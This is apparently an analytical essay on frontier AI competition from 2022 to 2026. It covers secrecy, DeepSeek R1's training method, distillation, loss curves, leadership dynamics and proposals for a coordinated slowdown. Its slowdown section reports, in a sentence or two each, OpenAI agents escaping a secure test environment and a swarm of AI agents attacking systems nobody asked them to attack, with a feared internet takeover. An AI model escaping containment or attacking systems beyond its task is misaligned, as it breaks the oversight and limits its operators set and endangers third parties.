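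SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, and that spring some observers said that xAI had conceded the race. Its agreement to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic supports their view, since a developer determined to win would probably keep its chips. However, xAI kept the rest of its second data centre.

By August both companies looked much stronger. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* describes new models from each in the same week:

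- SpaceX's Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on Artificial Analysis' index, and slightly less than Anthropic's Fable 5 Max.
- Meta's new models were competitive at a much lower price. One of them, Muse Glimmer, has open weights and is small enough to run on a laptop.

SpaceX had also agreed to buy Cursor, a fast-growing maker of coding software, for $60 billion. The deal would give Grok a ready base of paying users, which xAI had lacked.

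A high score on one index is not enough to show that Meta or SpaceX had come back. OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger unreleased models, so the gap was larger than public scores suggested. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios that he wouldn't say either company had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. A Meta employee also thought the company was still behind. In late November, Parekh and Pejic each counted two leading contenders, and neither of them included Meta or SpaceX.

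Still, both companies went from apparent failure to the edge of the leading group in little more than a year. Inflection and Character.AI could not have attempted this, because neither had a profitable parent to fund it through a bad year. A large company that falls behind should probably still count as a potential rival as long as it keeps its chips and income. Google may soon test whether that is true, having lost its chief scientist and other senior researchers in 2026.

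### A count of entries and exits

The next table counts American organisations that were training or preparing to train their own general-purpose models and had at least $1 billion for it from investors or a parent company. This is a rough test of whether a project was serious. Large companies seldom publish what they spend on their own models, so their starting years are partly guesses.

| Year | Added | Removed | Total at year end |
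|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Starting list: Google, Meta, OpenAI | – | 3 |
| 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection | None | 6 |
| 2024 | Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence, xAI | Inflection | 8 |
| 2025 | Reflection AI, Thinking Machines | None | 10 |
| 2026 | None | None | 10 |

Reflection AI, a startup from former DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models. Microsoft joins the list in 2024 because it hired Inflection's staff that year, in effect taking Inflection's place. It is not listed earlier because it had given OpenAI much of the computing its own teams wanted. xAI's merger with SpaceX does not change the count, since SpaceX continued to develop Grok.

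Adept and Character.AI never reached the $1 billion threshold. A threshold of $100 million would show much more turnover, because both would join the count in 2023 and drop out in 2024. The total for 2026 may be a little low, because other new startups could have passed $1 billion late in the year. It leaves out Discovery Loop, whose stated goal is scientific research. Adding Nvidia, which also trains large models, would raise each total from 2024 onwards by one.

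Investors and parent companies were therefore funding more American projects at the end of 2026 than in 2023, despite the well-publicised exits. The increase had slowed, though, and funding alone doesn't show that a project is competitive. SSI has released nothing, and Thinking Machines, Amazon and Microsoft have never had the leading model. Stanford HAI found only four companies near the top in March 2026, and Meta's recovery might add a fifth. Most of the projects that joined after 2023 have had little effect on the gap between first and second place.

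### What a financial bust would do

Either a negotiated slowdown or a crash could reduce the number of developers. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the American railways could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The railways are a fair precedent for consolidation in AI. After the panic of 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of American track went bankrupt. Bankers reorganised and combined them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track. Wheeler said in December 2025 that three companies already controlled two-thirds of AI computing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

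Those companies can also bear losses for longer than a startup can. The AI Now Institute argues that cloud owners can lose money on AI products for years and still gain overall, because other developers rent their computers. In a crash, they could use licence-and-hire deals to hire whole teams for less than in 2024, without a formal takeover that regulators could block.

According to Fortune (2026), many investors once thought a railway-style bust was unlikely because technology companies were paying for much of the boom out of their profits. That reasoning is less reassuring now that Amazon, Google and Meta are spending more cash than they take in and borrowed money pays for many of Anthropic's chips.

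The best reason to doubt Wheeler's prediction is that a crash would also make it cheaper to enter frontier AI. A large company that hires a failed rival's researchers still can't take back published methods or open weights already downloaded, and it might not get the hardware. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares the boom with the overbuilding of fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s and thinks that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy the assets cheaply. These owners would have no models to protect, so they would have good reason to rent to newcomers.

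The fibre bust shows how cheap such assets can get. Global Crossing listed assets of about $22 billion when it went bankrupt in January 2002, and a Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could similarly be left over for later companies to build on. It is more pessimistic overall, because today's cloud companies are better placed than past infrastructure owners to keep the gains.

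Chips also lose their value much faster than cable. Fibre laid in 1999 could carry traffic for decades, while a chip bought in 2026 will probably be too slow for frontier training within about five years. Newcomers would have only a short time to use the cheap hardware, and they would need to raise money just after investors had lost a great deal. They could plausibly still train models like Inkling, but competing with the leaders would be much harder. Wheeler is therefore more likely to be right about the few companies at the top than about the dozens below them.

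## 2023–2026: How rivals followed after the leaders stopped publishing

OpenAI published GPT-3's size, data sources and training settings in 2020. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave test scores, including 86.4% on the MMLU exams against 70.0% for GPT-3.5, but left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and safety as its reasons for withholding these details.

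OpenAI did disclose that it could forecast the result of a very expensive training run. It trained smaller models the same way, with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the formula L = aC^b + c to their results, where L is the loss, C is the compute and c is the loss that more compute cannot remove. OpenAI used the formula to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, and the prediction was accurate. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, using models with up to a thousandth of its compute. Those forecasts were mostly good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

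The GPT-4 Technical Report's graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Competitors could see that scaling laws still held for a much larger model, but they had to work out for themselves what such a model would cost.

Three months earlier, Ben Cottier had given a 70% chance that the top three developers would be more closed, on average, in each future year than they were in 2022. He thought they would do this to protect their lead and intellectual property, limit misuse and avoid attracting regulators. Google, which had published the size of PaLM in 2022, followed OpenAI in May 2023 by withholding the size of PaLM 2. Cottier also expected that, for at least five years, other developers would react to this secrecy by continuing to publish, and so far Meta, DeepSeek and others have done so.

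### How long GPT-4's lead lasted

Some of GPT-4's details probably leaked within four months of its release. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis published what it said were details of the model's design and training data, though OpenAI never confirmed them. The published figures imply that training took about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place on Arena from OpenAI in March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, and 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 by that November. DeepMind had surpassed GPT-3 only seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Secrecy may explain part of the longer delay, but GPT-4 also took almost 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and chips were scarce in 2023. Cottier's estimates suggest that hiding the training settings alone would not have raised followers' costs much, since knowing GPT-3's settings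 saved a copier about 8% of the compute bill, with a range of 1% to 20%.

### What OpenAI revealed about o1

A better test of secrecy came in September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI did not publish the training method, but its announcement contained several useful facts:

- OpenAI had trained the model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and an algorithm makes the behaviour that earns rewards more likely.
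- Scores kept rising as OpenAI spent more compute on this training, and also as it let the model reason for longer.
- The full version of o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, in one attempt. GPT-4o had solved 12%.

Competitors now knew roughly which approach to pursue and how large the gain could be, but not which problems OpenAI had trained o1 on or how it had rewarded the model's reasoning. OpenAI also hid the full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on a complicated method, such as using a second model to grade every step.

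### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview, and described a simpler method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with DeepSeek-V3 and gave it problems whose answers a program could check, by comparing a number with the known solution or by running the model's code. For each problem, training worked roughly like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts, for example 16.
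2. A program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded the right format.)
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the model to make attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems, so a competitor without a good pretrained model could not have used it as well.

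DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero this way, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. Its AIME score rose from about 16% to more than 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for sticking to one language. It then had the model generate many answers, kept the best, and combined them with examples of writing and other general tasks to train on about 800,000 samples.

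A final round of reinforcement learning used rewards from models that predict which answers people prefer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek could add these less exact rewards only after the model's reasoning was firmly established.

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December 2024:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
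| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and coding but was somewhat behind it in science. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000 in computing, about a twentieth of what it had reported for V3.

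DeepSeek had published its reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, in a paper on mathematics in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. It might therefore have reached R1 without o1, though probably later. Moonshot reported similar mathematics scores from its own reinforcement learning in the same week that R1 came out. Since two Chinese companies got these results at about the same time, it seems that OpenAI's announcement and the existing public research were enough for a capable team to build a similar model.

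Other companies may have needed longer. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's only did so in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic made the same advance a year later. The usual explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that AI agents had begun to help with its research. But Anthropic was already gaining something from post-training by February 2025, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.6 points higher than its predecessor on the company's own capability index with almost the same pretraining loss.

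### Staff and other developers' papers

Rivals could still hire people who knew the unpublished methods. In June 2025 Meta hired Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1 at OpenAI. A month later it made Shengjia Zhao, another former OpenAI researcher, chief scientist of its new AI lab.

A leading lab can pay people more to stay and sue if they take files, but California does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing researchers to stay out of the industry for up to a year. A year would have been long enough for the secret of o1 to lose most of its value, but these payments are expensive and delay only a few people.

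After the leaders stopped publishing, rivals could still learn from work that others published. R1's weights and paper gave every developer, including those that had never hired anyone from OpenAI, a tested method for building reasoning models. Useful ideas also came from outside the large companies. Programmers competing to train a small language model as fast as possible helped develop Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters, which Zhipu and Moonshot then used in much larger models.

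Training data is easier to keep secret than a model's design. A departing researcher can describe a new design in an afternoon, but a rival that learns how the leader filtered its text still has to build the dataset. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The experiments were tiny by frontier standards, so the balance may differ in large models.

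### Distillation and the disputes over it

A follower can also ask the leader's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. DeepSeek showed how well this works when it trained one of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on outputs from its own R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, compared with only 47% when reinforcement learning was applied directly to the same Qwen model.

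OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later replied that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected for V3 contained some. Distillation is unlikely to explain R1's main advance, because OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning and R1-Zero learned to reason by having its answers checked. But distillation could still have improved V3, which R1 was built on.

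In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute and supports tighter chip controls, but its claims are specific and concern its own customers.

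American developers have responded by closing suspicious accounts, verifying the identity of customers who want the strongest models, and showing summaries instead of full reasoning. These measures make distillation harder and may have contributed to Zhipu's recent delays. They can't stop it completely, because paying customers must receive useful answers, which they can save.

Some developers avoid distillation by choice. In describing its model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) accepted that copying another model is faster but argued that the resulting abilities are harder to steer. A company that depends on copying also has little chance of building a better model than the one it copies, at least in the copied abilities.

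### Keeping a model in-house

When a company sells a model, rivals learn what is possible, as they did from OpenAI's o1. A leader can prevent this only by keeping the model secret, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year. This also stops outsiders from distilling the model. But the developer gives up the revenue from selling it, which would be hard for companies with computing bills as large as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

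Both companies now do this for some months at a time. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic had three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and was using the strongest one internally. Both companies also guard information about how they work. METR, which evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers".

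### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI made an exception on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The losses were measured on a small set of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledged that this showed competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought developers urgently needed a shared measure for safety limits.

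Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI's new curve is much less useful to a competitor than the scaling laws of 2020, which related loss to compute. The new curve relates loss to a model's release date and gives no compute, model size or data. If OpenAI has found better methods, rivals can see that something worked but not what it was or what it would cost to copy.

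In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The figures are compatible with this. Loss fell 16% between GPT-4o, at 0.904, and GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, which by OpenAI's 2020 formula would take about 31 times as much compute. The models came out two and a half years apart, and compute growing at the usual 4.1-fold a year would have risen about 34-fold in that time. The comparison is crude, since the formula was fitted to web text and ignores the loss that no model can remove, but it suggests that much of the fall may have been delayed progress at the usual rate.

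The measurement may also exaggerate the change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. But that change came with GPT-4o, so it can't explain a break in 2026. Recent models also train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found similar results for open-weight models on code, web text and other material, so this effect is probably small.

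Anthropic's own data make a pure measurement error less likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) answered OpenAI on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because the companies use different data and units. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, more than twice as fast. Part of this acceleration arises because the last figure is for an unreleased model, while the others are for released ones.

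Compute explains less of Anthropic's progress. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, which is under five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Kaplan credits better algorithms, which Anthropic has not published. So the leaders do seem to have unpublished methods. But the sevenfold figure probably overstates how much those methods improved in 2026, because OpenAI was also recovering from a poor period.

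### How to tell whether rivals have caught up

Rivals would need to do more than match the leaders' pretraining loss to match their models. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models and estimated that capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall.

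A fair test of pretraining would measure each company's base model by its loss per byte on the same private text, which does not depend on how the model divides words into tokens, and would account for the compute used to train it. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the small American startup Magic, does this for several open models. Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of roughly $500,000, by combining dozens of changes to its own model's design, training and data. A small team can evidently find large savings that the Chinese leaders have not published, but Magic could not compare its model with OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because neither company gives outsiders access to its base models.

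Independent evaluators could make that comparison without revealing anyone's methods. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let such evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. For now, the best public evidence comes from open-weight models. Magic cites figures showing that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, used compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2 had a year earlier. That is close to the usual rate of progress, so Moonshot showed no comparable jump five months after OpenAI's loss began falling faster.

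## 2019–2026: Whether a leader can pull away, and whether it can afford to slow down

Many people conclude from the crowded field that no developer will ever gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, set out their argument before attacking it. It has four premises:

1. Technology improves gradually, and large jumps from a single discovery are very rare.
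2. No project can produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined.
3. Innovations spread through trade and theft, so some rivals will always be only slightly less powerful than the leader.
4. If the leader threatens to dominate, those rivals will combine against it.

Since 2020, followers have usually matched the leaders' models within a year or so, which supports the claim that innovations spread. Nobody has tested the claim about coalitions, because no developer has been strong enough to provoke one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubted that claim. He noted that the second to tenth most powerful states could together defeat the strongest, but they rarely try. A coalition of companies would also have to keep its inventions from the leader, which is hard when thousands of people know about them and any one of those people could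 leak or sell them.

### A short lead in a fast-moving field

The argument also assumes that a rival slightly behind in time is only slightly less powerful, but a six-month lead can mean a small or an enormous gap in power, depending on the speed of progress. Kokotajlo compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, when a country 30 years ahead of everyone else might have been able to dominate them. If AI makes technology advance 10 times faster, the equivalent lead would be three years, and if 100 times faster, about four months. Leads of that length are ordinary.

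Kokotajlo later wrote that "the original argument made a big mistake", which he had noticed while answering his critics. One weakness is that faster progress may also shorten leads. If AI makes both research and copying ten times faster, a lead that would have lasted three years lasts about four months, and the leader is no further ahead than before. The argument works only if copying speeds up less than research does. Kokotajlo had given a reason to expect this, arguing that a human spy would still need years to rise through a rival's ranks, however good spying technology became.

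Paul Christiano, whom supporters of the many-rivals argument often cite, objected instead that a project that keeps its inventions to itself gives up the money it could earn from them, so it soon has less to spend than rivals that trade. If its technology were good enough to outproduce everyone else, it could gain the same power by selling products. Kokotajlo replied that investors and rich parent companies will fund losses for years, as Google was then doing for DeepMind, and that a company can sell a service without revealing how it works. A government could also tax a booming economy to pay for one secret project. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead this way, but thought a single company was much less likely to.

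Both men were partly right about the developers of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their methods, and often their newest models, secret, but they still need customers or lenders to pay for their computing.

### A different method from a small group

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that the decisive system will not come from the present path. He defends a view close to Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement" from the 2008 debate and its rematch. Humans all have roughly the same brain design, and it is simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify. With it, people invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a powerful and fairly simple learning method that AI researchers have not yet found.

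He thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which would limit them to roughly what people already know. The undiscovered method might train and run on something like a single gaming graphics card. If so, a handful of researchers could find it while testing small models, and the number of companies with billion-dollar data centres would not affect who wins.

Someone might object that people would already have found such a profitable method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier. But a few ideas did arrive late, such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

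Critics have several better replies. An incomplete version of the new method would probably appear first and attract money and imitators while it was still weak. Researchers have also built several alternatives to the transformer that perform about as well, which suggests that scale matters more than design. Byrnes's supporters answer that these designs may all share the same limits. The claim about imitation has weakened too, since a model that learns by having its answers checked, as DeepSeek's R1 did, can find solutions that no human wrote down.

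Cheap computing makes Byrnes's scenario easier to believe. By one rough estimate, a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, about as many as GPT-3's training run used. In 2025 that much computing cost about $200,000, which a small company or university department could afford.

But cheap hardware would also help imitators. If a new method runs on a gaming card, anyone who learns it can use it, and the large companies could run far more copies than its inventors. When Britain's *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906, it made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany had a similar ship in service within three years because it already had the shipyards. A small group would therefore need to turn its first good results into an overwhelming lead before anyone copied it. Byrnes expects that step to be short, but that expectation is the least certain part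 of his case. His argument shows that a different method could surprise the many companies following the current one, but it gives little reason to think this will happen soon.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A leader might also pull away on the present path if its AI begins to do much of its research. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to double its research speed. By the time the follower reaches the same point four months later, the leader has made eight months of progress at the old rate, so the gap in capability has doubled. But if the follower's research then also doubles in speed, the follower can cover that gap in four months, so its lag in time is still four months.

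The lead in time grows only if the follower gets a smaller boost than the leader. If the follower's research speeds up by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, it is six months behind after progress that would previously have taken a year, and eight months behind after progress that would have taken two. A follower with fewer chips could easily get a smaller boost, since AI systems that do research need computing power both to think and to run experiments. But a leader that sells its coding agents gives its rivals part of the same boost.

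Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that AI already automates a major part of AI research. He cited METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026.

Forecasters have moved in the same direction. The AI Futures Project estimates when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In its second-quarter update, the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again and said it was somewhat more confident in them. Its original model relied on METR's measure of task length, so these forecasts and Clark's argument rest partly on the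 same evidence.

Agents' results on direct tests of research ability have been less impressive. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both answers. Agents do best when a program can check whether they have succeeded, and much of research can't be checked that way.

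AI could still be speeding up research that people direct. Even an agent that can't answer an open research question can write code for many experiments in the time an engineer once needed for one.

But the work that AI can't do limits the total gain. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each. If AI made four-fifths of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would be only 3.6 times as fast. The evidence that AI is speeding up research is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can already do research without people.

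It is also unclear who would benefit from faster research. The strongest developers all have capable models of their own, so a few companies could pull ahead of the rest well before any one of them gains a clear lead.

### What unreleased models hide

Nearly every public comparison of developers uses released models, so it partly measures how long each company waits before releasing. The real lag equals the public lag, plus the leader's waiting time, minus the follower's. Suppose a follower appears to be five months behind. If the leader keeps a new model in-house for three months and the follower releases its own after one month, the follower is really seven months behind. If both wait three months, the public figure is right.

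Companies that release open weights tend to publish soon after training, because what they gain from a new model is mostly attention and adoption. Anthropic, by contrast, had three unreleased models in the autumn of 2026. The usual estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months is therefore probably too low. When two companies are both secretive, outsiders could overestimate or underestimate the gap between them. In early 2021, outsiders would have ranked DeepMind well behind OpenAI in language models, although DeepMind had already trained a better one than GPT-3.

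*The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* points out that current models help build successors the public has not yet seen. A developer could keep its best AI research assistant for itself, sell a weaker one, and appear level with its rivals while pulling ahead of them. Outside tests of research ability would miss such a lead if they used only released models.

The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 reveal only a little about these internal models.

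### Why no leader wants to slow down alone

Close rivals also make it risky for a leader to stop and work on safety. If a developer four months ahead paused for a year and its rivals kept their pace, it would end up eight months behind. Rivals that depend on copying the leader would slow down too, so it might fall less far behind, but few companies would want to take that risk.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research might advance faster than people can understand or control it. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories, who included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

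A developer can still stop briefly. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. A pause of days or weeks sets a developer back much less than the one- or two-year pause that some people now want.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for a longer slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

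In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn how to make such systems safe. This is the best argument for slowing down now rather than earlier or later.

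He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. It loses little ground in the race by taking that step, whereas the limits on pace were to come through coordination with competitors. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. Amodei still rejected a complete stop, because he did not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. He also acknowledged a conflict in Anthropic's strategy. The company thinks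 leading gives it more influence over its competitors' safety practices, but leading also speeds up the field.

### The antitrust problem

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. Three days later, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026).

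The companies disagreed about whether this was legal without special permission. Amodei wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Lehane did not expect to need one and pointed out that airlines already share sensitive safety information. His comparison works well for reports of accidents or security flaws, but less well for a joint limit on progress, which some legal experts think would be an illegal agreement to restrict output.

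On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the former xAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to competitors replacing "individual accountability" with a private agreement, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lawyer argues that a private agreement would also be dangerous because profit-seeking companies would control the safety rules.

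American precedent helps the plaintiffs. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors could not justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The AI companies' best defence is probably that they never made an agreement. Much of the reported evidence is public statements, and four executives can all favour a slowdown without agreeing with each other to slow down.

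### Whether a joint slowdown would entrench the leaders

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called the proposals "a cartel by another name", in which the dominant companies would write the rules for everyone else. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, since both could protect them from new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Gomez also has an interest, since Cohere competes with these companies, but that doesn't make his objection wrong.

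The effect on competition depends on who has to slow down. Suppose a follower is six months behind and the leaders cut their speed in half. If the follower is exempt, it catches up in a year. If the limit also applies to the follower, it needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's current level, so the leader's advantage in time doubles. Critics are right about a rule that also slows followers, but much less right about one that binds only the few most capable developers, like the FRONTIER Act, a bill backed by OpenAI that would require outside audits only of the top companies.

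A badly designed limit could help the leaders in another way. If they agreed to release models more slowly but kept improving them in private, competitors would see less of what was possible. Any useful limit would have to cover unreleased models, which is a good reason for letting evaluators work inside the companies. The evaluators would need to be independent of those companies, or Gomez's complaint about who sets the rules would still apply.

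The government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An antitrust exemption also has powerful opponents in Congress. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

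Even a legal agreement among all the American developers would gain only limited time. If they went at half speed while a Chinese rival five months behind continued at full speed, the rival would catch up in ten months. The Americans would by then have delayed their progress by only five months, far short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, so they would probably slow down too, and chip controls could slow them further. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking an agreement with China.

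He welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House had announced in September. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president opposed closer cooperation even after making progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. A hotline lets the two governments warn each other about accidents, but it doesn't let them check how fast the other's developers are moving.
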